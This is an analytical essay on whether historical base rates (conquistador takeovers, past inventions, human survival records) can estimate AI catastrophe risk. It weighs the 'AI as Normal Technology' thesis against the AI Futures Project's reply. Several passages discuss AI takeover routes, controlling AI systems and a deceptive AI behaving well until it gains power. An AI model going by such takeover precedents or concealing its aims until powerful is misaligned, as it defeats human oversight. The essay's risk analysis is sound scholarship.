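- Hernando de Soto arrived in 1539 with about 600 people. Half survived.
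- Luis Cáncer, a missionary, landed in 1549 with a handful of companions and no soldiers, and local people killed him on the shore.
- Tristán de Luna brought 1,500 soldiers and colonists in 1559. A hurricane destroyed most of his fleet five weeks after he landed, and the colony starved.
- Pedro Menéndez de Avilés founded St. Augustine in 1565, the only lasting success.

| Cases counted | Total | Successes | Rate |
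|---|---|---|---|
| The largest empires in the Americas | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Those two and the failures that Kokotajlo guessed | 8 to 14 | 2 | 14% to 25% |
| The seven Spanish expeditions to Florida listed above | 7 | 1 | 14% |
| The same without Soto and Cáncer, who didn't come to found a colony by force | 5 | 1 | 20% |

The rates differ because they measure different things. Kokotajlo's two empires were the two largest targets in the Americas, so he didn't cherry-pick within that class. But two cases are very few, and a count of all the large societies that the Spaniards or Portuguese reached would include China and Japan, which neither conquered. The Florida figures count attempts to settle a region that had no empire, which is a more modest goal than conquering one.

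Soto's failure is the most informative. He had served under Pizarro in Peru and hoped to find riches on the same scale. He had more than three times as many people as Pizarro started with, and the same kind of weapons and experience, the two advantages Kokotajlo credits for the conquests. Yet he wandered for more than three years without conquering anything. One plausible reason is that nobody in the region ruled millions of people, so Soto could not gain control of that many by capturing one man. The commenter who doubted the speed of the conquests made a similar point about the Maya, who were more fragmented than the Aztecs and held out better. If that is right, highly centralized societies are easier to seize than fragmented ones, though divisions within an empire help the invader.

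The failures also change how one should read Kokotajlo's point about infighting. *Ambiguous Authority* (2017), a history article, describes how rival conquistadors fought over the coast of Venezuela in the 1530s. Antonio Sedeño had a royal contract to conquer Trinidad, but he met fierce native resistance there, and a rival Spaniard then imprisoned him. Another leader, Jerónimo de Ortal, lost his command to a mutiny. In 1537 two armed Spanish factions confronted each other on a riverbank, each claiming to act for the king. Cortés succeeded despite infighting, but infighting may still make most expeditions fail, and we can't tell from the successes alone whether it does.

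Success also affected the written record. *Ambiguous Authority* suggests that Cortés's victory persuaded the crown to forgive him for disobeying the governor of Cuba. According to SuperSummary's study guide to Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, conquistadors who paid for their own expeditions needed royal favour and could go to prison if they failed, so they exaggerated their achievements and declared conquests complete too early. Restall writes that this gave their chronicles "an air of inevitability". Even an accurate list of the winners may therefore make their victories look quicker and easier than they were.

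A proper count would list attempts before looking at their outcomes. The contracts that the Spanish crown granted to conquistadors would be a good starting list, because officials wrote them before anyone knew how the expeditions would turn out. A historian could take every contract from a fixed period and record the size of the force, its weapons, its local allies, how the target society was governed, and whether the Spaniards still controlled the place after, say, twenty years. The list would need additions such as Cortés, who sailed without permission. The attempts also aren't independent, because Pizarro interviewed Cortés before he left and modelled his strategy on Cortés's.

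Even a low success rate per attempt might not reassure anyone. If each expedition has a one-in-seven chance, the chance that at least one of seven succeeds is

1 − (6/7)⁷ ≈ 66%

assuming that the attempts are independent. Six of the seven Florida expeditions failed, but Spain needed only one success. If many AI systems had the opportunity to seize power, people would have to stop every serious attempt. How far the numbers themselves carry over to AI is doubtful, since hurricanes and starvation caused many of the conquistadors' failures.

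### A catalogue of precedents

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay online by January 2026 and also published in the journal *SuperIntelligence*, takes the method much further. It pairs thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong with cases where something similar has already done serious harm. Its author, who wrote it with extensive help from AI, aims to show that worries about superintelligence follow "recurring failure modes in our world".

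The part on takeover includes Cortés, Pizarro and the Portuguese along with about fifteen other cases. These include the Norman conquest of England, the Bolsheviks' seizure of Petrograd in 1917, and Sam Altman's return as head of OpenAI five days after its board dismissed him. Later parts pair other dangers with cases such as cancer, which grows by diverting the body's blood supply and evading its immune system, and the Franciscan order, which began with a vow of poverty and ended up with property and political influence. The summary of Cortés mentions his alliances with discontented subject peoples but attributes the conquest to a "tiny coalition", a poor description of an army of more than 80,000.

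One reader called the essay "my go-to reference" for when people ask "but how could an AI actually take over?" Another predicted that others would "find it useful source material". The list is well suited to answering that question. The Manchus entered Beijing after a Ming general allied with them against rebels, while the East India Company started as a trading firm and gradually acquired an army and the power to tax. Someone who can imagine a takeover only as a war against robots learns from these cases that there are other routes, each of which may need its own defence.

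A long list also protects against errors in individual cases. Another reader found that one of the essay's examples, a Soviet factory that made huge useless nails to meet its quota, came from a 1954 cartoon in a satirical magazine. If three independent cases each had a one-in-five chance of being a legend, the chance that all three were would be below 1%. Cases that differ in the right ways can also answer objections, as Albuquerque does for people who attribute the conquests entirely to disease. Beyond that, extra cases add very little. Once a reader accepts that small groups of people have taken over large societies, the remaining doubt is whether a machine could do the same, and more human conquerors don't reduce it.

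Yet a list of twenty feels stronger than a list of three, probably because people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. The essay encourages this by using words that describe frequency. It says that a smarter and better organized newcomer "typically" rebuilds its surroundings to suit itself, that revolutionary movements "almost always" find that their most urgent task is to grab power, and, in its conclusion, that "again and again" the losers were people who let a more capable force inside their defences. Supporting these claims would require a count that includes newcomers whom the locals expelled, absorbed or kept under control.

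A reader made nearly this objection. They asked for an analysis of the many cases in which biology and society successfully fight back, noting that a great deal of life flourishes despite cancer and parasites and that most governments aren't controlled by their own national guard. They didn't think a list of failures was a compelling argument for risk unless the author also showed that such defences wouldn't work against superintelligence. The author agreed that including successful defences would have made the essay stronger. The role hypothesis predicts this outcome once someone points out that a list of possibilities is being used in place of a rate, though here the two seem to have agreed already that the risk was worth studying. Neither suggested how many successful defences there are for each failure.

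## Past inventions and the missing extinction

Humanity has survived every past invention, including many that alarmed people and some that did great harm. Each survival seems to count as a successful defence. This record is the simplest base rate that optimists have, and to use it they need only assume that AI is one more invention that alarms people.

Etzioni was using this argument when he said, in the remark Russell quotes, that every technological innovation has frightened people. Some opponents of AI regulation put it more formally. They say that good forecasters start from base rates and that the base rate for human extinction is zero, so any estimate of the danger from AI ought to start from zero. Others count predictions instead of inventions. People have announced the end of the world many times, most famously in recent years for December 2012, and it hasn't come. On this view,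 warnings about AI belong with those announcements, and some also share their mix of approaching apocalypse and hope of immortality.

### What failed predictions can show

Past inventions that proved safe are evidence about how dangerous inventions are, while failed predictions of disaster are evidence about how far to trust people who give warnings. By Bayes' rule, the failed predictions give the optimist little support. Suppose that 1% of inventions like AI are catastrophic, and that people raise the alarm about all the catastrophic ones and 90% of the safe ones. An alarm then multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 1/0.9, which raises the probability from 1% to about 1.1%. With so many false alarms, a warning barely changes the estimate. It would lower the estimate only if people were more likely to fear safe inventions than catastrophic ones.

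Some predictions also failed because people acted on them. Scientists warned that chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed in 1987 to cut their use, and the worst forecasts didn't come true. Counting that warning as a false alarm would be a mistake, because it helped limit the damage. A list of predictions also leaves out dangers that nobody foresaw.

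The resemblance to doomsday movements is still a fair reason to start with some doubt. But it is only one piece of evidence, and a tenth failed prophecy adds little to the first nine. The doubter then has to check whether people who warn about AI have better reasons than those who relied on an ancient calendar.

### Estimating a rate from zero events

Dividing the number of past extinctions by the number of past inventions can't give the right forecast of extinction risk. The result is zero whether there has been one invention or a thousand, and because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds, no evidence could ever raise an estimate that starts at exactly zero.

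Statisticians usually start from a prior spread over all the rates that might be true, then update it with the record. A convenient family of priors is the Beta distribution, which has two settings, a and b. After s catastrophes in n inventions, the chance that the next invention is a catastrophe is

P(next is a catastrophe) = (a + s) / (a + b + n)

so a and b work like imaginary catastrophes and imaginary safe inventions added to the real ones. For extinctions, s is 0.

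Setting a and b to 1 gives the uniform prior, under which every rate is equally likely, and the formula becomes Laplace's rule, 1/(n + 2). Setting both to 0.5 gives the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and near 1, and the formula becomes 0.5/(n + 1). The last row of the table is for someone who initially thought such inventions had only a 1% chance of ending humanity.

| Prior | Before any record | After 10 safe inventions | After 100 | After 1,000 |
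|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 8.3% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Doubter's, Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 1% | 0.09% | 0.01% | 0.001% |

Ten safe inventions cut the second and third estimates by the same factor of 11. The doubter's final estimate is fifty times lower than that of the person with the Jeffreys prior because it started fifty times lower, though both people may sincerely say they are following the historical record.

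It is also possible to do without a prior and ask how high the rate could be before the record became surprising. The rate at which n inventions in a row would turn out safe only 1% of the time is

1 − 0.01^(1/n)

If each invention carried the same independent risk of causing extinction, a run of ten safe inventions would have less than a 1% chance of occurring if that risk were above 37%. For a run of 100, the threshold is 4.5%. Ten safe inventions are therefore good grounds for rejecting a risk of one in two per invention, but not a risk of one in five.

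### Which inventions belong in the count

The number of inventions is as open to dispute as the prior. Since most inventions never had the means to end humanity, the count should include only those that a reasonable person at the time could have feared in this way. Freitas-Groff worked from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, used the Jeffreys prior, and counted in three ways:

- all the inventions for which he could construct a story of an extinction-like catastrophe;
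- the fairly distinct categories into which those inventions fall;
- the number of past inventions he would probably have found threatening, judging by the share of today's emerging technologies with plausible claims of extinction risk.

The three counts give extinction risks of 0.61%, 5.0% and 6.33% for the first fifty years after an invention. Working backwards through the formula gives counts of 81 inventions, nine categories and about seven inventions. The tenfold range comes entirely from one person counting the same list in different ways. The counts for the first ten years are a little higher, at 91, ten and between seven and eight, presumably because some inventions are too recent to have a fifty-year record.

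His weighted averages for fifty years are 3.94% (arithmetic) and 2.78% (geometric). The table lists them alongside his figures for species that met a more capable one and for known extinction threats such as asteroids, supernovae and biological weapons.

| Class | 10 years, arithmetic | 10 years, geometric | 50 years, arithmetic | 50 years, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening inventions | 3.63% | 2.54% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
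| More capable species | 1.64% | 0.10% | 6.69% | 0.52% |
| Known extinction threats | 0.001% | 0.00007% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

Counted this way, the optimists' reference class, inventions, gives a higher risk than the pessimists' reference class, species, in three of the four comparisons. The exception is the fifty-year arithmetic mean, where the few very high human figures raise the average for species.

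This result depends on a prior that starts at 50% and on a short list, so it doesn't mean that inventions have been more dangerous than clever apes. With nine cases, the Jeffreys formula can't give less than 5%, however harmless the nine were. Even the longest list, with 81 inventions, gives about one in 160. To reach one in 10,000, an optimist would need 4,999 past inventions that people could reasonably have thought might end humanity. Nobody has such a list, so an estimate that low has to come mostly from the prior.

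Freitas-Groff thinks the invention figures are too high to use as a forecast. He suggests treating them as an upper bound, because they start from a 50/50 prior and leave out everything else we know, including how long humanity has already lasted. He also gives the reference class of past inventions little weight, although he says superhuman AGI perhaps fits it most obviously.

The figures for known threats would support an optimist's case much better, since their fifty-year arithmetic mean is about 700 times lower than the one for inventions. But many of those figures come from astronomy, and none come from a count of inventions. Freitas-Groff also notes that AGI would probably be more damaging than an accidental hazard because it would be an agent.

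A doubter can also defend a low prior without listing past inventions. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 paper on possible causes, notes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the many environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. That is a good reason to think extinction is difficult. But the paper also expects further breakthroughs to make even more devastating weapons possible, which is a reason not to treat the next invention as a random draw from the earlier ones.

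### A record that could only be clean

Observation selection affects the record of inventions too, because nobody could be alive to observe that an invention had caused human extinction. For the same reason, every prediction of human extinction that we can check has failed. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that this effect makes people underestimate the risk of rare disasters. The objection applies to the optimists' argument as a claim about how often inventions cause extinction, though Bostrom also cites the Neanderthals to show what can happen.

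In their simplest model there is one possible disaster, such as an eruption on the scale of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago. P is the chance that it happens in a given period, and Q is the chance that humanity survives if it does. Among the people who are alive to look back, the share who find the disaster in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and colleagues set the chance of an eruption, P, at 0.5 and the chance that life survives one, Q, at 0.1. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 have no eruption, and life survives on 50 of the rest. That leaves 550 planets with people on them, of which 50, or 9.1%, have an eruption in their history. Someone who estimated the chance of an eruption from those histories would get a figure 5.5 times too low. The error grows as Q falls, and for disasters that kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that past frequencies deserve no confidence at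 all. They call the region of unobservable disasters the anthropic shadow.

Ćirković and colleagues' main example of the mistake involves a technology, the particle collider. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees considered the fear that colliders could destroy the planet by triggering a collapse of the vacuum. They pointed out that cosmic rays strike the Earth and the Moon with far more energy than any collider could soon reach, and that both had survived this for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues object that Earth must have survived for anyone to be here to make this argument. Max Tegmark and Bostrom later avoided the problem by using the ages of planets. If such collapses were frequent, observers would mostly find themselves on planets that formed early, but Earth formed relatively late. From this they estimated the rate in a volume the size of the Milky Way at less than one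 collapse per billion years.

Applying the argument to inventions would mean that the optimists' record is no evidence of safety. If we were certain to find zero extinctions in our past, ten safe inventions couldn't lower anyone's estimate of the risk, and a person with the Jeffreys prior would stay at 50%. Ćirković and colleagues don't make this claim. They write mainly about natural hazards, and think we can rarely learn much about man-made ones from the statistics of deep history.

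The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this idea entirely in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He argues that survival pushes our estimate of the disaster rate in two directions. Life's long survival is evidence that deadly disasters are rare, but given that survival, the true rate is probably higher than the recorded one. He thinks the two effects cancel out, so a long record is about as reliable as a long series of coin tosses.

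The cancellation is easier to see if we add a second set of 1,000 planets where the chance of an eruption is only 10%. Life still survives one eruption in ten, and we don't know which set Earth belongs to.

| | Eruption chance 50% | Eruption chance 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 500 planets | 900 planets |
| Eruption, life survives | 50 | 10 |
| Eruption, life ends | 450 | 90 |

People who find no eruption in their past could be on any of 500 planets in the first set or 900 in the second, so they should be 64% confident that eruptions are rare. Thomas imagines a Martian who follows events on Earth but is in no danger from its volcanoes, and so could observe any history of Earth. A Martian who saw no eruption would also be 64% confident that eruptions are rare.

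The shadow appears if people on Earth compare only the survivors. A clean record is common in both sets, at 99% of inhabited planets in the safer set and 91% in the other, so it hardly distinguishes between them, and people end up 52% confident that eruptions are rare. This comparison leaves out the number of survivors, which is 910 inhabited planets in the safer set and 550 in the other.

Thomas accepts that selection can make evidence useless. A woman who fishes a pond with a net that has six-inch holes learns nothing about whether it has small fish from catching only large ones. But if somebody designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish. He argues that our existence is like the second net, because whether we exist depends on how common fatal disasters are.

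The disagreement is over whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. Thomas says that what we ought to believe depends on the evidence we have, and that whether we could easily have had different evidence doesn't matter in itself. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 forum post, had already argued against correcting for the effect, though its author said they were extremely uncertain.

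His view is easier to accept for inventions than for ancient volcanoes, because people were here before the inventions were. Someone born in 1930 could have reasoned in 1945 that if nuclear weapons were almost certain to kill everyone within fifty years, they probably wouldn't live to see 1995. Reaching 1995 was evidence against such a high risk, even though the person could never have observed the alternative. If this is right, optimists can count the absence of extinctions without correcting for the fact that only survivors can observe it, but with ten inventions the Jeffreys prior still gives a risk of a few per cent for each.

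### Two hundred thousand years of survival

Humanity's own survival is a much longer record than any list of inventions. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to limit the risk from all natural causes together, including causes that nobody has identified. They assumed a constant yearly risk μ, so that the chance of lasting t years is

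e^(−μt)

If the yearly risk of extinction had been one in 14,000, humanity would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. Counting from the emergence of the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers the one-in-87,000 figure to one in 870,000.

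Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested whether observation selection could explain this record. They supposed that early humans had to pass some further step, such as language or science, before anyone could study the past. If the risk of extinction was high and the step came at a random time, the few lineages that reached it would mostly have done so early. If the risk were one in 1,000 a year and the step took a million years on average, typical survivors would look back on only about 1,000 years. A record of 200,000 years is still evidence of a low risk, and in this model the upper limits on the risk rise by less than a factor of two.

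The limits fail only if the step takes a long and nearly fixed time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The extinction rates of other mammals, which depend little on whether we are here to measure them, are also below the limits of one in 14,000 and one in 87,000.

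These limits don't apply to AI, because they cover only risks that have stayed the same or declined over human history. People who lived 100,000 years ago survived ice ages and volcanoes, but they didn't face nuclear weapons, so their survival is no evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons. The formula and standard that gave a limit of one in 87,000 a year for natural causes exclude only risks above about one in 35 a year when applied to the 81 years since 1945.

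Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that man-made risks are greater than natural ones. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, the risk of extinction that year was at least one in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the natural rate. Both the odds and the one-in-a-thousand figure are guesses. They add that a century ago the danger from nuclear weapons might have seemed extremely implausible, and they warn against dismissing later technologies, including artificial general intelligence, for the same reason.

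Their reasoning also weakens Freitas-Groff's case for treating his invention figures as an upper bound. He thought the figures were too high partly because they ignored humanity's long survival, but nearly all of that time came before anyone had built a weapon that could plausibly threaten the whole species. That survival does show that humanity is hard to wipe out with the kinds of shock that occur in nature, such as cold and famine. It therefore supports a low prior for extinction from inventions that would kill in those ways, but gives much less support for a low prior when an invention might act against people on purpose.

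## AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, is the best-known case for expecting AI to behave like earlier inventions. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor argue from how electricity, computers and the internet spread through the economy, rather than from a count of inventions. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep control of, and that doing so will require neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. The term doesn't imply that AI is minor, since it also covers electricity.

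### How electricity spread

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages that public discussion tends to merge. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which use grows. Methods can improve very fast while little changes elsewhere, because each later stage has its own speed limits.

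Narayanan and Kapoor take their main illustration from the economic historian Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos hardly affected the productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed electric power found that it saved them little. The gains came once they redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. Firms could learn this only by experimenting, industry by industry. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to require similar reorganisation, so they think its economic effects will take decades.

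Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI was already spreading slowly in areas where mistakes can do serious harm. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that are hard to foresee. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

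Outside such areas, Narayanan and Kapoor relied on an August 2024 survey, which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made the hours it was used for about 25% more productive.

The comparison with past technologies is the part of the essay closest to a base rate, because historians can date and measure how long those technologies took to spread. But the essay uses only about three cases (electricity, computers and the internet). Narayanan and Kapoor use them to identify what slowed adoption and argue that the same causes apply to AI, rather than averaging how long each technology took to spread.

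### Control, cars and planes

Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI accidents as a problem for the companies that build and use the systems, with regulation where those companies fall short. They accept that companies often compete by neglecting safety, and list American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboats, mines and early aviation as examples. In their account, these companies could leave workers and customers to bear the cost of accidents, and stopped competing this way once regulation made them bear it themselves.

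The safety record of transport supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In the early 1920s about 24 people died on American roads for every 100 million vehicle miles, and a century later the figure was a little over one. Commercial aviation has improved by an even larger factor. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in the first decades of the car, people didn't consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility.

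Narayanan and Kapoor also find that safer companies did better in self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as the most cautious of four, became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and the outcome is still open. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety caused the success, but four companies are a small sample, and a company with more money can afford both to be careful and to wait. They describe social media as an exception, where companies arguably neglected safety and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is much harder to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm than a crash to a car.

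Cars and planes became safer because people investigated the crashes and changed the designs and the rules. This is good evidence about accidents that people survive to investigate, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's claim that the first serious failure of a superintelligent AI would leave nobody to try again. Narayanan and Kapoor instead answer that claim by arguing that organisations require a system to work reliably on less important decisions long before they let it make important ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A deceptive system might behave well only until it had enough power to stop doing so, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on, partly with the help of other AI systems.

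### A median without probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they view as the median outcome and don't try to quantify probabilities. They argue that a well-grounded probability needs either a reference class of similar past events, as insurers have for car accidents, or a precise model, as poker players have for cards. For AI risk, they write, there is "no useful reference class nor precise models". Their essay therefore doesn't offer a base rate for catastrophe, and the previous section's estimates from zero extinctions wouldn't meet their standard.

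"AI as Normal Technology" uses the past in two ways. It draws on history to explain why technologies spread slowly and how institutions catch up with them. It also assumes that patterns from earlier technologies will apply to AI "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary", which puts the burden of proof on those who expect AI to be different. The role hypothesis predicts that optimists will offer frequencies, but the most influential optimists decline to.

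A median forecast also gives little information about rare outcomes. One person might think there is a 95% chance that AI turns out normal and a 5% chance of a takeover, and another might put those figures at 60% and 40%. Both expect the normal outcome in the median case, but the second is a pessimist in the sense used here. Narayanan and Kapoor's central forecast could therefore be right without resolving their disagreement with someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe.

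"AI as Normal Technology" sets aside catastrophic misalignment by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was always near 0% or 100%, and further measurements resolved it. The paper argues that a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because that figure mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, and more observation won't remove that uncertainty. It calls a risk speculative if we don't know whether the true risk is zero and research could find out, and it puts catastrophic misalignment in this category.

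In the arithmetic introduced earlier, a speculative risk is one where most of the uncertainty is about P(possible). A possibility proof is evidence about P(possible), so people who hold this view should take a good one seriously.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

In its reply, the AI Futures Project disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, and in most cases it replaces their precedent with another.

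The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive users of a technology set the pace of its diffusion, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most conservative. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, sign contracts and train staff, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The reply cites surveys in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These surveys count everyone who uses AI at all, so they don't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's low figure for the share of working hours that involve AI. The project's better argument is that its scenario depends on rapid adoption only by AI companies, the government and the military. Factories needed decades to reorganise around electricity, but AI companies are skilled at using AI, face little regulation and can use it to speed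 up their own research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation of AI research to increase gradually. The AI Futures Project agrees that growth will be continuous, but compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous and dangerously steep.

Both sides use driving to argue about how fast AI can advance. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to the danger of learning from mistakes on real roads. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how much data today's systems need, and that could improve. A reader who had taught people to ride motorcycles doubted the comparison, noting that new riders steer correctly without anyone explaining how, perhaps because they reuse abilities that evolution gave them. If so, most of the learning happened before the teenager's few months of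 practice.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project replies that people have repeatedly mistaken the best performance so far for the best possible, and compares this to measuring the fastest human runner and concluding that 25 mph is the speed of light. One reader noted that athletic records improve by smaller and smaller amounts, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view at least as well.

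Narayanan and Kapoor compare controlling AI to cybersecurity, where email filters and secure browsers block most fraud whatever the criminal intends. The AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligent opponent should be compared to foreign intelligence services, not ordinary criminals. An agency that expects a hostile state to target it has good computer security, but also works hard to make sure its staff aren't spies, which is the equivalent of alignment. Both sides agree that control can work on AI systems close to human ability, so their disagreement is about whether AI will stay at that level.

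The AI Futures Project's most direct attack on reasoning from base rates targets the category of speculative risk. It argues that nuclear war doesn't have an objective probability either. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 below 16% and another quarter put it above 40%. The historical rate is one nuclear conflict in 80 years, but no sensible forecaster would stop there, because that rate would stay the same even if a president announced a launch on live television. The difference from AI is one of degree. I find no reply to this in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, which also warns about the erosion of social trust without a precise model of it.

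The AI Futures Project also draws on the start of the Covid pandemic. On March 3, 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the virus. "Growthers" extrapolated its spread and expected a global pandemic. "Base-raters" thought very bad scenarios were unlikely, because most of the world doesn't change quickly most of the time. The growthers were right, but one case is limited evidence about which school to trust in general, and the AI Futures Project itself mentions a false alarm, the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet. It says it is only asking people to use their best judgement under uncertainty, instead of acting as if an uncertain danger were certainly absent. The comparison also helps pessimists less than it seems to, because growthers were extrapolating infections, which were the harm itself. A pessimist about AI can extrapolate capabilities, but needs a separate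 argument that those capabilities would lead to catastrophe.

Their last disagreement is about how far ahead to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor write that trying to predict electricity at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution would have been futile. The AI Futures Project lists problems that people wish they had tackled decades earlier, including climate change and antibiotic resistance. People could identify the causes of those problems in advance, so the list doesn't show that anyone could have prepared for electricity in 1780.

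### Slow and still dangerous

Other critics accept much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about the speed of AI's impacts but deny that it tells us much about danger. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) describes their reasoning as a jump from gradual impacts to continuity with past technologies, and from there to the conclusion that AI is normal. The essay calls this a non sequitur, because a transformation can be slow and still be unlike any before it. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting a gradual path over the next few decades to systems that could replace people in much of what they do. If that is his view, the post suggests, "normal" is the wrong word for it.

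The journalist Derek Thompson took a similar position in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He agreed that AI was changing the labour market slowly, as a normal technology would, but he was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. He also thought AI was unusual because it develops abilities its makers don't expect, and that this could justify extraordinary regulation.

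In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan replied to Thompson in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that their arguments about jobs and misuse had always been separate. The first rests on slow diffusion, while the second rests on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more and how well society can absorb the damage. They add that an attacker can do damage without waiting for organisations to change how they work.

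This concession limits what the electricity analogy can show. Electricity's 40-year delay is a reason to expect offices to adopt AI slowly, but it doesn't suggest that criminals will. By the same logic, it offers little reassurance about an AI system that acts on its own. Kapoor and Narayanan say the electricity precedent doesn't support calm about catastrophe.

### "But AI is different"

An optimist might reply that pessimists have made their position impossible to test. AgentMa (2026), in *But AI is Different*, describes a pattern in three arguments:

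- People have controlled coerced populations for millennia, so they can control AIs. Pessimists answer that slaves had human goals and limited power, while a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien.
- Humans and chimpanzees don't single-mindedly maximise anything, so there is little reason to expect AI to. Pessimists answer that enough intelligence will find something to optimise.
- AI systems aren't improving themselves without limit, because computing power holds them back. Pessimists answer that a more capable system would find a way around the limit.

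AgentMa argues that in each case the pessimist rejects the precedent by imagining a future system so powerful that the comparison no longer holds. Nothing today's AIs do can count against a claim about a system that doesn't exist yet, and whoever describes that system can give it any differences that would support their argument. AgentMa calls the premise "self-sealing" and says it is why well-informed people with the same facts can put the risk at anything from 0.01 to 0.5.

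Bayes' rule supports part of this charge. If every possible observation is equally likely whether or not a premise is true, the likelihood ratio is always 1, so evidence never changes anyone's confidence in the premise. Someone who starts at 0.01 or 0.5 stays there. But evidence can't raise confidence either, so a pessimist who defends the premise this way can't use evidence to support a high estimate.

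AgentMa argues that historians still disagree about what ended slavery and how much the internet added to GDP, even with full archives, so predictions about an unprecedented system should be even less reliable. In a reply posted under the essay *But AI is Different*, Luci, a self-described autonomous AI agent, argues that if it is hard to show that AI falls outside a reference class, it is just as hard to show that AI belongs in one. Luci concludes that wide uncertainty is reasonable, and that it calls for caution when one of the outcomes is so much worse than the others.

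That last step would not persuade Narayanan and Kapoor. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so they see uncertainty as a reason against restrictions.

Another reader, Vivek S., gives the best answer to AgentMa's charge. He accepts that the history of technology is a good guide to how fast AI will spread. But he thinks it is dubious to conclude that AI won't automate human thinking because electricity, television and phones didn't, since there is a much clearer mechanism by which AI could. By Bartha's test, that mechanism is a critical difference between AI and the earlier inventions. Generators have been safe in one respect because they don't pursue anything. A pessimist who says that AI is different because it pursues goals has named a property that people can look for in real systems, so the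 argument isn't self-sealing. It becomes self-sealing if the pessimist changes the property each time someone checks for it.

If the pessimist identifies a real difference between AI and past technologies, AI no longer belongs in the optimist's reference class, but the pessimist still needs another source for any probability estimate.

### Two classes, two records

Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project have traded precedents at length, a pattern known as "reference-class tennis." Narayanan and Kapoor cite factories and phishing, the AI Futures Project cites ChatGPT's users and foreign spies, and neither has a rule that would settle the exchange.

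The philosopher Alan Hájek explained why no simple rule exists for choosing a reference class in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007). Any event belongs to many classes, and its frequency differs from one to the next. A fifty-year-old mountaineer's chance of living to eighty depends on whether an insurer counts her among all women, all mountaineers or all women who climb. Hájek argued that versions of this problem affect the main accounts of probability, including those that treat it as a degree of belief, although philosophers had often seen it as a problem only for people who define probability as frequency. His solution was to treat probabilities as conditional. On this view, the probability of catastrophe given that AI is a general-purpose technology and the probability given that AI is a more capable agent can both be correct, but people still have to decide which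 one to act on.

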